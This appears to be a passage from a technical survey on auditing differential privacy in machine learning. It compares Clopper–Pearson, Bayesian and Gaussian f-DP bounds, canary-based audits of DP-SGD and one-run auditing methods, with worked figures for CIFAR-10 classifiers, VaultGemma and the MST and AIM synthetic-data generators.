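The sample size also limits how large an ε the direct formula can give. If an attack makes no errors in 1,000 runs of each kind, the upper bound on each error rate is 0.37%, and the direct formula gives an ε of 5.6. No attack can give a higher value with this number of runs, so this audit could never refute a claim of ε = 8. From the same result, the Gaussian route gives a μ of about 5.4, which converts to an ε of about 36. The difference of about 30 comes entirely from the assumed shape of the trade-off curve.

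Dorseuil and colleagues repeated an early audit by Jagielski and colleagues on a small network that distinguishes two kinds of clothing in photographs. For each claimed ε, they trained 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without, used half of them to choose the threshold and calculated the bounds from the other half at 99% confidence. They inserted the canary four times, which makes it easier to detect, and divided the resulting ε by four to compensate. Against a claim of ε = 8, the original method gave an average lower bound of 0.94. But with 500 models of each kind, even a flawless attack would have given only about 1.1, so the result can't show whether the true ε was close to 8 or far below it.

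To compare the routes when the attacker has every advantage, Nasr and colleagues audited DP-SGD on an otherwise empty dataset, with an auditor who sees every update. The Gaussian route needed about 1,000 observations to give a lower bound close to the accountant's ε. The direct formula needed 100 million to come equally close, or about 250 million according to an appendix to their paper.

### Treating every update as a trial

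Even 1,000 observations take a lot of compute if each one requires training a model. Nasr and colleagues reduce this by collecting observations within a training run. Their auditor has white-box access, so each of the thousands of noisy updates can serve as a separate trial.

The canary in this version is a gradient and not a record. The most effective one in their tests was zero everywhere except at a single position, where it had the largest value that clipping allows, C. At every training step, the procedure is as follows:

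1. The software draws two batches from the ordinary training data, clips the gradients, adds up each batch and adds Gaussian noise to both sums.
2. It adds the canary gradient to the second sum only.
3. It calculates the inner product of the canary gradient with each of the two sums. Each inner product is one observation.
4. It updates the model with the first sum, which doesn't contain the canary, and moves on to the next step.

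An inner product multiplies two lists of numbers position by position and adds the results. Because the canary is zero at all positions but one, the inner product equals the noisy sum at that position times C. Ordinary gradients are spread over very many positions and contribute very little there. After rescaling, the observations follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the noise multiplier, and the canary moves the mean from 0 to 1, so each step has μ = 1/σ.

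From here the auditor proceeds as before, with a threshold, two error counts, two Clopper–Pearson bounds and a lower bound on μ. This μ describes only one step, so the auditor then has to extend it to the whole run. Nasr and colleagues convert the per-step bound into a noise level and give it to a privacy accountant, together with the sampling rate and the number of steps. They don't simply add up the squares of the per-step μ values, because random sampling keeps the combined curve from being exactly Gaussian.

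VaultGemma gives an idea of how precise the bound can be. Its μ is 1.64 for a step that is certain to include the canary, so a threshold halfway between the two means would make both error rates about 20.6%. An auditor who could have watched 1,000 steps would expect an upper bound of about 23.2% on each rate and a μ_lower of 1.46, equivalent to a noise multiplier of 0.68 instead of 0.61. From this slightly higher noise, the accountant would compute an ε somewhat below the published 2.0. A multi-run audit would have a much weaker signal, because it would have to detect the canary in the finished model after random sampling had kept it out of nearly all the batches.

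The auditor measures the clipping and the noise but relies on the developer's description of the sampling. If the software draws its batches incorrectly, the per-step observations will probably not reveal it, as Nasr and colleagues acknowledge. The method also pools observations from different steps as if they all came from the same pair of distributions. This assumption is reasonable for an artificial gradient of fixed length, but less secure for a planted training record, whose gradient changes as the model learns.

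Nasr and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. They trained an image classifier for 2,500 steps, which yields 2,500 observations of each kind. The audit takes the equivalent of two training runs. The table gives the lower bounds on ε they reported at 95% confidence, using Clopper–Pearson bounds on both routes.

| Claimed ε (δ = 10⁻⁵) | Lower bound with the f-DP curve | Lower bound with the direct formula |
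|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 3.40 | 1.37 |
| 8 | 5.80 | 3.63 |
| 16 | 11.14 | 5.25 |

At a claimed ε of 8, the f-DP curve gives a lower bound of 5.80, while the direct formula gives 3.63 from the same kind of observations. The f-DP curve's advantage is largest for weak guarantees, where the direct formula is limited by the maximum bound it can produce. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because Dorseuil and colleagues revised the f-DP bounds downwards in 2026 after rerunning the audit on another network with a validly chosen threshold. The comparison between the two methods does not depend on the exact values.

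### Bayesian intervals

Using two separate Clopper–Pearson bounds wastes some of the information in the counts, because the formula for μ_lower then assumes that both error rates are at their upper limits at once, which would require two unlikely sampling errors. *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by treating the two rates together.

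Their method starts with the Jeffreys prior for each error rate, a standard choice when almost nothing is known about the rate in advance. After k errors in N trials, this updates to a beta distribution with parameters k + ½ and N − k + ½. Because the two groups of models are independent, multiplying the two updated distributions gives a joint distribution over the false positive and false negative rates.

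Each value of ε permits only some of these combinations. The probability that ε is below a certain value, say 2, is the total probability of the combinations that ε = 2 permits. Repeating this for every value gives a distribution for ε. Removing 5% from each end leaves a 90% credible interval.

In one example, 100 trials without the target record produce 25 false positives, and 100 trials with it produce 35 false negatives. Calculating a separate interval for each error rate and combining them gives a range for ε from 0.295 to 1.489, with a nominal confidence of 90%. According to the joint distribution, this range contains ε with a probability of 99.8%, so it is much wider than necessary. The 90% credible interval runs from 0.522 to 1.268.

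Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues estimate that their method requires about 500 observations to determine ε to within 0.15 for an attack that is right 60% of the time, compared with about 1,500 for Clopper–Pearson. In experiments on image and text classifiers with 1,000 observations, their intervals were 34% to 40% narrower when both methods gave a finite result.

The Bayesian approach also works with a Gaussian curve. Nasr and colleagues showed this by calculating which combinations of error rates each μ permits. For the audit with 50 false positives and 600 false negatives in 1,000 runs each, μ has a 95% posterior probability of being above about 1.26, while the Clopper–Pearson method gave a lower bound of 1.18. In their CIFAR-10 audit at a claimed ε of 8, the Bayesian method raised the lower bound from 5.80 to 7.09 with the f-DP curve, and from 3.63 to 5.07 with the direct formula.

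A credible interval has a different meaning from a confidence interval, so these higher numbers are not simply better versions of the same bound. A 95% confidence bound has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, whatever the true parameter is. A 95% credible interval contains the parameter with 95% probability given the counts and the prior, but for some values of the parameter the method can be wrong in more than 5% of audits. Nasr and colleagues warn that comparing the two may be "slightly unfair". They also note that the Bayesian calculation has no exact solution and that it is unclear how the numerical approximation affects the soundness of the bound.

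The difference between Clopper–Pearson and credible intervals is easiest to see when the attack detects almost nothing. In one experiment, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues attacked models trained with ε = 10, using a threshold so low that the attack answered "member" in 999 of 1,000 trials. In the remaining trial, it correctly answered "non-member" for a model trained without the target record. The Clopper–Pearson interval runs from zero to infinity, so it rules out no value of ε. The 90% credible interval runs from 0.15 to 6.4, but its lower end is above zero only because of that one correct answer, which could easily have been due to chance.

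With any realistic number of trials, this method puts the lower end of the interval above zero even if the training reveals nothing. This happens because the joint distribution spreads its probability over all combinations of error rates, and hardly any of it falls on the line of combinations that ε = 0 permits. The excess is often tiny, and no developer claims ε = 0, so it seldom matters when the aim is to estimate how much an attack reveals. It matters more when an auditor wants to accuse a developer of a false claim, because the developer can reasonably ask how often the method leads to false accusations. A confidence bound directly limits how often they occur.

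The upper end of a credible interval applies only to the attack that the auditor used, so an upper end of 1.268, for example, does not guarantee that ε is at most 1.268. *MCMC for Bayesian estimation of Differential Privacy from Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) warns that treating a given attack as the strongest possible one leads to overconfident estimates of privacy. It proposes a joint model that treats both ε and the attack's strength as unknown. Under this model, an attack's many errors can be explained partly by its weakness instead of all counting as evidence of strong privacy. The resulting estimate depends on the auditor's prior assumptions about the attack's strength.

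## When is a Gaussian curve the right one to fit?

An audit that uses the Gaussian formula produces a lower bound on μ and an ε converted from it. Only the ε depends on the true trade-off curve being Gaussian. In the earlier example with 50 false positives and 600 false negatives, the lower bound of 1.18 on μ holds with 95% confidence whatever the curve's shape. Converting that bound to an ε of 5.3 uses the Gaussian curve to extrapolate from error rates measured near 5% to far rarer events.

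Nasr and colleagues justify this extension with an analogy. Someone who knows that data follow a normal distribution can estimate its mean and variance from a few samples, and then calculate how often extreme values occur without having seen any. If the distribution is not normal, the calculated frequency can be badly wrong.

### A sound guarantee that appears to fail

Randomised response is a survey technique for sensitive yes-or-no questions. Each respondent gives the true answer with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and the opposite answer otherwise, which satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε and δ = 0. At ε = 4.38, respondents give the wrong answer 1.24% of the time, so an attacker who assumes every answer is true has false positive and false negative rates of 1.24%.

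The Gaussian formula gives a μ of 4.49 for these two rates, or an ε of about 28.5 at δ = 10⁻⁵. An auditor who compared this with the stated ε of 4.38 would accuse the developer of a gross violation, although the guarantee holds exactly.

The mistake comes entirely from the conversion to μ. Gomez and colleagues prove that every procedure with parameter ε and δ = 0 is μ-GDP for μ = −2Φ⁻¹(1/(e^ε + 1)), which is 4.49 here, and no smaller μ is consistent with the attacker's error rates. But randomised response has the angular trade-off curve, and the Gaussian curve touches it only at the corner and the two ends. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the Gaussian curve with μ = 4.49 implies that an attacker could detect up to 92% of members, when the true limit is 8%.

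Collecting more data makes the error worse. With 1,000 runs of each kind and 12 errors in each group, μ_lower is about 4.07 and the converted ε is about 25, while the direct formula gives 3.8, correctly below 4.38. As the number of runs grows, the converted ε approaches 28.5.

An auditor therefore needs to know which curve the developer claimed or which mechanism the developer used. If the claim is a value of μ, the auditor can compare μ_lower with it directly. If the claim is only an ε and a δ for an unknown mechanism, the direct formula is the safe choice. Even when the documentation specifies Gaussian noise, faulty code may produce something else. A μ_lower above the claimed μ then shows that the claim is false, but it doesn't give the true ε.

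*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025), a survey by Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, notes that several published audits state their results as (ε, δ) although their methods test f-DP or μ-GDP.

### Translating a stated ε and δ into μ

Developers usually publish an ε and a δ. If the procedure has a Gaussian curve, an auditor can solve the conversion formula for the μ at which δ(ε) equals the published δ. For example, an ε of 8 corresponds to μ = 1.67 at δ = 10⁻⁵ and μ = 1.53 at δ = 10⁻⁶.

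This is the largest μ that the published pair permits. The procedure's actual μ may be smaller, because software often converts the requested ε into a noise level through an intermediate definition of privacy, and an inexact conversion adds a safety margin.

*Tight Auditing of Differential Privacy in MST and AIM* (Ganev, Annamalai and Kulynych, 2026) gives an example using MST and AIM, two widely used methods for generating synthetic tables of personal data. Both methods count how often each value occurs in the real table, add Gaussian noise to the counts and generate artificial records that match the noisy counts. The user sets ε and δ, but internally both methods use zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), a definition with a single parameter ρ that makes it easy to track the privacy loss from Gaussian noise. For purely Gaussian mechanisms, the Gaussian curve's parameter is μ = √(2ρ).

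For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻², the internal route gives μ = 0.45, while the reversed conversion formula gives about 0.53, which means weaker privacy. They differ because the software uses a numerically stable but conservative conversion to ρ, so it adds more noise than the user's ε and δ require.

To find out which figure describes the software, Ganev and colleagues generated 10,000 synthetic datasets. Half came from a table of ten identical records, [0, 0, 0], and half from the same table with the record [1, 1, 1] added. They trained a classifier on the synthetic records and the noisy counts to distinguish the two groups, chose its threshold on separate data, and computed the final error rates from 4,000 held-out outputs. This gave a Bayesian lower bound on μ of about 0.43.

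Measured against 0.45, the attack found nearly all the leakage that the noise permits. It would look rather weak if 0.53 were used instead, although most of the gap would come from the extra noise.

To check whether the code adds the intended noise, the auditor should use 0.45 as the benchmark for μ. Showing that the published ε and δ are false requires a lower bound on μ above 0.53. A bug that raised μ to 0.50 would violate the internal guarantee but not the published one.

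The audit covers only part of MST and AIM. Both methods normally also choose which combinations of columns to count, using a mechanism whose noise is not Gaussian. Ganev and colleagues fixed this choice in advance and used the whole privacy budget for the noisy counts, so that a Gaussian curve would apply.

The accounting also matters for DP-SGD. Gomez and colleagues found μ = 1.57 for an image classifier with a published guarantee of ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Converting that guarantee directly gives μ = 1.67. A μ of 1.57 corresponds to an ε of only about 7.4 at the same δ, so the published figure somewhat overstates the leakage.

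### How random batches change the curve

DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise, but its trade-off curve is not exactly Gaussian, because each batch contains only a random part of the data. Consider an attacker who sees one noisy sum. If the record is in the training set, it enters the batch with probability q. With probability 1 − q it stays out, and the sum then carries no information about it. The lowest possible false negative rate is therefore a weighted average of random guessing and the Gaussian curve:

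(1 − q)(1 − α) + q·G_μ(α), with μ = 1/σ.

Nasr and colleagues audited such a step with q = 1/4 and σ² = 0.3, using 10,000 observations. They compared the measured errors with predictions from a numerical privacy accountant and from a Gaussian curve with the same ε at δ = 10⁻⁵. Both predictions overestimated how well the attacker would do, particularly at high false positive rates.

The formula gives the size of the effect for the Gaussian curve. The table lists the results for the same settings, where ε is about 7.0 at δ = 10⁻⁵. A Gaussian curve with that ε and δ has μ = 1.48.

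| False positive rate | Highest true positive rate for the sampled step | μ calculated from that point | True positive rate permitted by G_μ with μ = 1.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.7% | 1.16 | 5.4% |
| 1% | 8.5% | 0.95 | 20% |
| 10% | 25% | 0.61 | 58% |
| 50% | 62% | 0.30 | 93% |

If the curve were Gaussian, the third column would be the same in every row. Here the calculated μ depends on where the auditor sets the threshold. Even with a perfect attack and unlimited data, an auditor who measures at 10% gets μ = 0.61, which converts to an ε of about 2.5 instead of 7.0.

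Random sampling causes the opposite error to randomised response. The curve shows more leakage at rare events than a Gaussian fitted to common errors would suggest, so the converted ε is too low. The audit may therefore miss a violation, but it won't report a false one. Nasr and colleagues likewise describe the Gaussian approximation for sampled steps as conservative in practice. To detect more, they recommend very low false positive rates and carefully chosen thresholds. Their step-by-step audit avoids the problem because it puts the canary into every batch.

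The averaging carries over to a complete training run in simple cases. *General-Purpose f-DP Estimation and Auditing in a Black-Box Setting* (Askin, Dette and colleagues, 2025) studies a DP-SGD run on ten numbers, with ten steps and half the data in each batch. The attacker sees only the final result. The record may or may not take part in each step, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely patterns of participation. Each pattern gives a Gaussian curve with its own μ, and the exact trade-off curve is the average of all 1,024.

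### The central-limit approximation

Real training has far too many steps for such a list. Dong and colleagues offered a shortcut based on a central limit theorem. As the number of steps grows and each step reveals less, the combined curve approaches a Gaussian curve, even if the curves of the single steps have another shape. For DP-SGD with T steps, the limit has the parameter

μ ≈ q·√(T·(e^(1/σ²) − 1)).

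For the image classifier, with σ = 9.4, q = 0.33 and 2,000 steps, this gives μ = 1.56, close to the 1.57 that Gomez and colleagues calculated from the exact curve.

The shortcut fails for VaultGemma. Its published settings give a μ of roughly 0.05, which converts to an ε below 0.3 at the published δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the accountant's figure is 2.0. The noise multiplier is only 0.61, so a single batch that contains the sequence, combined with an extreme draw of the noise, can raise the likelihood ratio by a factor of more than e². This happens so rarely that it hardly affects an attack with 5% false positives. But a δ of 10⁻¹⁰ concerns events this rare, and the central-limit approximation leaves them out.

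A developer who relied on the shortcut would thus promise too much privacy. A guarantee has to lie on or below the true trade-off curve, and the theorem does not establish whether the approximation lies above or below that curve after a finite number of steps. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by Gopi and colleagues showing that, for DP-SGD, the approximation lies above the true curve and understates the privacy loss.

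VaultGemma also shows why an auditor shouldn't translate a published (ε, δ) pair into μ without checking the shape of the curve. Translating its ε = 2.0 directly gives μ = 0.33, which would permit an attack with a true positive rate of 9.4% at a 5% false positive rate. The central-limit estimate, which is more reliable for common errors than for rare ones, puts the highest achievable true positive rate at only about 5.5%, even for an attacker who saw every noisy update. An audit at that false positive rate would therefore yield a μ far below 0.33, however good the attack was.

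### Calculating the curve numerically

Modern accountants avoid the approximation by tracking a privacy loss distribution. The privacy loss of an observation is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, and it varies with the random noise. As Gomez and colleagues describe it, the calculation has four stages:

1. The accountant finds two distributions for a single step that are at least as easy to tell apart as the outputs on any pair of neighbouring datasets.
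2. It calculates how the privacy loss is distributed under each of the two, rounding the values to a fine grid in the safe direction.
3. It combines the steps. Likelihood ratios multiply, so their logarithms add up, and a fast Fourier transform gives the distribution of the total quickly even for thousands of steps.
4. It reads off the trade-off curve. For each possible threshold on the total loss, α is the probability of exceeding the threshold without the record, and β is the probability of not exceeding it with the record.

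Gomez and colleagues compute Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β) at every corner point of the finished curve and take the maximum, which is the smallest valid μ. Auditors apply the same formula to attack results, but here it is applied to the best possible attack at every threshold. The resulting μ is a proven guarantee that does not rely on a limit theorem. The method also works outside machine learning. For the algorithm that protected the 2020 US census, it gave μ = 2.702 within seconds on a laptop, while an earlier analysis of the trade-off curve took more than nine hours on 96 processors.

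An auditor can use such curves in place of Gaussian ones. The auditor keeps the stated sampling rate and number of steps, finds the highest noise level whose curve still permits the observed errors, and takes the ε for that noise level. Nasr and colleagues' accountant returned only one ε for each δ, so they approximated the curve from several (ε, δ) pairs. Ten pairs were enough for a good approximation, with a loss on the order of 0.1 in the final ε.

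### How well a Gaussian curve fits

Gomez and colleagues measure how good a fit is by its regret, the smallest amount one must subtract from both error rates along the exact curve to bring it to or below the reported curve. For the image classifier, reporting μ = 1.57 has a regret of about 0.1 percentage points, while reporting only the pair (8, 10⁻⁵) has a regret of 21.7 points.

They regard a regret below 1 point as good enough. A regret this low guarantees that the reported curve overstates an attacker's best possible advantage, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, by at most 2 points. As a rule of thumb, DP-SGD meets this standard if the noise multiplier is at least 2 and training has at least 400 steps. The rule assumes add-or-remove neighbours and batches that actually include each record independently. More noise and more steps improve the fit, but the sampling rate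 affects it irregularly. VaultGemma's noise multiplier is well below 2.

Low regret is not quite enough for an auditor. A shift of one percentage point is negligible at a false positive rate of 10%, but enormous at one in a million, the region that determines ε at δ = 10⁻⁵. Gomez and colleagues also compared the curves on logarithmic scales, and in the examples they plotted, the Gaussian curve followed the exact one closely on those scales too.

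They advise against relying on μ in several cases:

- **Mechanisms with only a single known guarantee.** In their example with randomised response, the regret is 5.8 points, and the Gaussian curve is far too pessimistic at low false positive rates.
- **Mechanisms that can fail completely.** No finite μ describes them.
- **Report-noisy-max.** This mechanism adds noise to several scores and publishes only which one is highest. It is part of PATE, a training method in which many models vote on labels, and nobody has yet found a general formula for its trade-off curve.
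- **Noise that adapts to the data.** Methods such as smooth sensitivity and propose-test-release have proofs only for ordinary differential privacy.

In these cases they recommend publishing the tightest guarantee available, if possible the full curve, alongside the usual ε and δ.

### Estimating the curve without choosing a family

An auditor who doesn't know the mechanism can estimate the shape of the curve from the attack scores. In *Auditing Differential Privacy Guarantees Using Density Estimation*, Koskela and Mohammadi (2024) sort the scores from the two groups of outputs into histogram bins. For any chosen ε, the auditor can estimate the corresponding δ by adding up, over all bins, the amount by which one group's share exceeds e^ε times the other's. The method doesn't require knowing the noise or the sampling rate, which earlier white-box audits needed for precise results.

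Askin and colleagues use smooth density estimates instead of bins and calculate the best test for telling the two estimated distributions apart. On small mechanisms that output a single number, 1,000 samples gave a fairly accurate curve, and with 100,000 the error was barely visible. But the estimate has no confidence level at a given sample size, so it can't support an accusation by itself.

For a formal test, they use the estimated curve to find the point where the claimed guarantee looks weakest, train a classifier for that point and draw a confidence region around its two error rates. The auditor reports a violation only if the whole region lies below the claimed curve. Detecting a violation this way took 10 million samples for a Gaussian mechanism with a claimed μ of 0.5 and a true μ of 1, and 100 million for a DP-SGD run whose developer had counted five steps instead of ten. With the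 Gaussian formula, an auditor using the best attack would typically need only about 150 runs of each kind to detect the first violation.

This requirement comes mostly from allowing for the possibility that a better classifier exists. In the margin on each error rate, that allowance is at least 24 times as large as the one for sampling error. An auditor needs it to locate the true curve, but not to refute a claim. To refute a claim, an auditor can test any fixed classifier on fresh samples and use ordinary confidence bounds.

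Shi, Wang and Ma (2026) prove in *When Are Trade-Off Functions Testable from Finite Samples?* that without some assumption about the two distributions, no test can reliably separate procedures that satisfy a claimed curve from procedures that violate even a weaker one. For any number of samples, the worst-case rates of false alarms and missed violations add up to at least 100%, which is no better than tossing a coin. This is because a violation can occur on a set of outcomes so irregular that no test can locate it from the samples.

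Shi and colleagues construct a test that limits false alarms for any pair of distributions. It is also guaranteed to detect large enough violations with high probability if the likelihood ratio rises or falls steadily with the score, as it does for two bell curves of equal width. The test checks every threshold at once, which requires a wider margin. With 1,000 observations of each kind and 95% confidence, the margin is 4.7 percentage points on each error rate. In the audit with 50 false positives and 600 false negatives, this margin lowers the bound on μ from 1.18 to about 0.92, which is too low to refute a claim of μ = 1.

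The number of samples needed also depends on how badly a procedure violates its claim, which the auditor doesn't know in advance. *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* (Kutta, Dunsche and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a method that lets the auditor examine the data as they arrive and stop once the evidence is sufficient. The method tests the whole trade-off curve and keeps its statistical guarantee without a preset sample size, so detecting a large violation takes far fewer training runs than detecting a subtle one.

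## Can a single training run supply enough evidence?

A sequential test can save training runs, but it still needs many. Testing a single canary in VaultGemma with 1,000 models trained on the canary and 1,000 trained without it would mean repeating the model's 100,000-step training 2,000 times. In *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) call such demands on developers of large models "both unrealistic and economically infeasible". They instead train one model and test thousands of canaries in it.

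Nasr and colleagues' step-by-step audit needs only about two training runs, but it assumes the developer's description of the sampling is correct. A one-run audit also tests the sampling, because the canaries go through the same random sampling as the rest of the data.

### Many coin flips, one model

The audit has five steps:

1. The auditor prepares m canaries and flips a fair coin for each one. Heads puts the canary into the training set, and tails leaves it out. All other training data stay in.
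2. The auditor trains one model on the resulting dataset.
3. The auditor computes an attack score for every canary, including those left out.
4. The auditor guesses "member" for the canaries with the highest scores and "non-member" for those with the lowest, and abstains on the rest.
5. The auditor compares the guesses with the coin flips, counts the correct ones, and calculates the smallest ε that makes so many correct guesses plausible.

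With black-box access, the auditor can score a canary by how much the model's error on it fell during training. With white-box access, the auditor multiplies each update by the canary's clipped gradient, as in the step-by-step audit, and sums the results over the run.

Abstaining matters because most canaries have scores in the middle, where members and non-members look alike, and guessing on them would lower the share of correct answers. But an auditor who makes very few guesses can't rule out luck. The auditor should set the number of guesses in advance, since choosing it after seeing the scores makes the stated confidence level less reliable.

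The calculation depends on the coin flips that decide which examples are included in training. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) identifies this random inclusion as the key assumption of both multi-run and one-run audits, so neither method applies directly to a finished model if nobody randomised which examples it was trained on.

### Why the usual intervals fail

Clopper–Pearson bounds assume independent trials. In a single run, all the canaries' scores come from one model, so any chance event in training can affect them all at once. An auditor therefore can't simply count false positives and false negatives among the canaries and calculate the bounds as before.

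A procedure that publishes its entire training set with probability 10%, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 0.1. If the auditor uses 1,000 canaries, every guess will be right in one audit out of ten. An auditor using the usual bounds would treat these as 1,000 independent successes and reject the claim with great confidence, although it is true. The auditor would therefore wrongly reject the claim in 10% of audits while promising an error rate of at most 5%. Adding canaries wouldn't help, because all the successes come from one random event.

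According to Steinke and colleagues, some earlier auditors attacked several canaries in one model to save time, but had to assume independence without proof.

### The idea of the proof

When δ = 0, a short argument removes the need for independence. It starts by fixing one canary and revealing the coin flips of all the others.

1. Two training sets remain possible, one with the canary and one without. They are neighbouring datasets, and before training they are equally likely.
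2. The privacy guarantee allows no model to be more than e^ε times as likely under one dataset as under the other.
3. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the canary was in the training set, once the auditor has seen the model, are therefore at most e^ε to 1 and at least 1 to e^ε.
4. Whichever way the auditor guesses, the guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

This limit holds for every combination of the other coin flips. Even if the auditor learned that the first 50 guesses were all correct, the limit would still apply to the 51st. The guesses may depend on one another, but a high number of correct guesses is no more likely than it would be with independent tosses of a biased coin. The auditor can therefore compare the number of correct guesses out of r with a binomial distribution with r trials and success probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

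No general method can improve on this limit when δ = 0, because randomised response, applied to each coin flip separately, reaches it exactly.

### A small case

Suppose a developer claims ε = 1 with δ = 0, and the auditor makes 100 guesses. If the claim is true, each guess is right with probability at most 73.1%, so the auditor should expect no more than about 73 correct guesses. Fewer than 5% of such audits would produce 81 or more, so an auditor who gets that many can reject the claim at 95% confidence.

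If 90 of 100 guesses are right, the auditor finds the smallest ε that would produce 90 or more correct guesses with a probability of at least 5%. This gives a lower bound of about 1.6. The bound is below the ε of ln 9, or 2.2, that corresponds to the raw odds of 90 to 10, because it allows for luck. If 90% of guesses were still correct, the lower bound would be only 0.4 with 10 guesses, 2.0 with 1,000 and about 2.1 with 10,000.

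The number of guesses also caps the lower bound on ε, as the number of runs does in a multi-run audit. With 100 guesses, even a perfect score gives a lower bound of only 3.5.

### What a small δ costs

DP-SGD has a δ above zero, which complicates the proof because the procedure may expose some canaries outright, possibly many in the same run. Steinke and colleagues therefore add an allowance to the binomial probability. This allowance is at most 2mδ and usually much smaller, but it grows with the number of canaries, m.

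The allowance for δ has to cover very artificial procedures. Steinke and colleagues describe one that behaves normally in 95% of runs and concentrates its permitted failures in the other 5%. With 100,000 canaries, 1,510 guesses and δ = 10⁻⁵, such a procedure could expose each guessed canary with probability of about 1.3% in those runs, more than 1,000 times δ. Nobody expects DP-SGD to behave like this, but the general proof can't exclude it.

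Steinke and colleagues illustrate the effect with a mechanism that adds independent Gaussian noise to each of 100,000 coin flips. Each flip is −1 or +1 and the noise has standard deviation 2, so the mechanism has μ = 1 and a true ε of 4.38 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The best lower bound on ε is 2.675, which comes from 1,510 guesses, of which 1,439 are correct.

The raw odds of 1,439 to 71 correspond to an ε of only 3.0, so most of the gap from the true ε of 4.38 has little to do with δ or chance. Allowing for chance lowers the estimate to about 2.8, and allowing for δ accounts for the rest of the reduction. As with the direct formula for multi-run audits, the true ε describes observations that occur too rarely to be counted.

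### Results on a trained model

Steinke and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, with white-box access. They used the single-position gradients from Nasr and colleagues' audit as canaries, with a different position for each. With 5,000 canaries and δ = 10⁻⁵, the lower bounds on ε were 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5 for claimed values of 1, 2, 4 and 8. The canaries reduced the classifier's accuracy from 78% to 76% at ε = 8, so a developer could audit the model and still use it.

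None of these bounds is close to the claimed ε. An implementation error that doubled the true ε from 4 to 8 would probably go unnoticed, since the audit of a correct procedure with ε = 8 gave a bound of only 3.5. Steinke and colleagues also picked the number of guesses that gave the highest bound, which makes the figures somewhat too favourable to the audit.

Black-box audits, in which the auditor could insert only images and see only the final model, gave weaker results. Inserting too few images gave too little evidence, but with too many, the model apparently lacked the capacity to memorise each one. Adding ordinary training data weakened the audit further, although it had made no difference with white-box access. Steinke and colleagues leave open whether the final model leaks less than the privacy accountant's figure or whether their attacks were too weak to show the leakage.

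### Testing the whole trade-off curve

*Auditing f-Differential Privacy in One Run* (Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri, 2025) keeps the coin flips and the guesses but changes the calculation that follows to test a complete trade-off curve f instead of a single pair (ε, δ).

The calculation compares the probabilities of neighbouring numbers of correct guesses. Suppose an output leads to 90 correct guesses. If one of the correctly guessed coins had landed the other way and training had produced the same output, only 89 guesses would be right. The curve f limits how much less likely that output can become when one coin changes. So if 90 correct guesses are fairly likely, 89 can't be too unlikely, and the same reasoning applies to 89 and 88, and so on down.

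The auditor uses these links to look for a contradiction:

1. Assume that a procedure satisfying f would produce at least the observed number of correct guesses with a probability above 5%.
2. Calculate the lowest probability that f then permits for each smaller number of correct guesses, one after another.
3. Add up all the probabilities. If the total exceeds 100%, the assumption was false.

The auditor rejects the claim if the observed result has a probability of at most 5% under the claimed trade-off curve. To get a lower bound on ε, the auditor repeats the test for a series of Gaussian curves and reports the ε of the most private curve that is not rejected.

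The bound tightens because the calculation involves events of many different probabilities, and the full trade-off curve is accurate for all of them. A single (ε, δ) pair corresponds to a straight line that touches the Gaussian curve at one point, so it is too loose for almost all of these events. Using the full curve also removes the separate allowance for δ, which grows with the number of canaries.

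The next table compares the methods on Gaussian noise, assuming the best possible attack makes its expected number of correct guesses. The tests used δ = 10⁻⁵ and 100,000 canaries, except in the last row, where they used a million.

| μ | True ε | Lower bound from one (ε, δ) pair (Steinke and colleagues) | Lower bound from 60 pairs | Lower bound from the full curve (Mahloujifar and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
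| 2 | 9.99 | 4.99 | 5.01 | 8.16 |
| 1 | 4.37 | 2.61 | 2.71 | 3.61 |
| 0.5 | 1.99 | 1.33 | 1.35 | 1.59 |
| 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.82 |

In the fourth column, the auditor applies the older test to 60 pairs on the same Gaussian curve and rejects the curve if any pair fails. This hardly helps, because each test still uses only one straight line. Mahloujifar and colleagues attribute the remaining gap in the last column partly to simplifications in their numerical procedure that later work might remove.

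As with the Gaussian formula, the quality of the resulting ε depends on the family of curves the auditor chooses to test. For DP-SGD, Mahloujifar and colleagues hold the sampling rate and number of steps at their stated values and vary only the noise.

They also propose a variant in which the auditor prepares several versions of each canary, inserts one at random and then tries to identify which one was inserted. With ten versions, a random guess is right only 10% of the time, so each correct answer is stronger evidence and the auditor needs fewer canaries.

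### Mechanisms that one run can't audit tightly

A better calculation can't recover information that a single run doesn't reveal. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2026), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, work out how much a one-run audit could find with ideal canaries, the best possible guesses and unlimited computing power. They study the case δ = 0 and begin with three procedures that offer no differential privacy at all, so that their true ε is infinite:

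- **Name and Shame** picks one record at random and publishes it. The auditor can be certain about one canary but knows nothing about the others, and a single correct guess could be luck.
- **All or Nothing** publishes the whole dataset with a small probability and otherwise publishes nothing. If that probability is 1%, the auditor's expected share of correct guesses is 50.5%, since 99 audits out of 100 reveal nothing.
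- **XOR** publishes only whether the number of included canaries is odd or even. Someone who knew all the other coin flips could work out the last one with certainty. The auditor's guesses must not use the coin flips, so with more than two canaries they are right only half the time.

A multi-run audit can detect the violation in all three cases, given enough runs. It fixes every record except the one being tested, so the attacker knows the rest. It also repeats training until rare outcomes occur.

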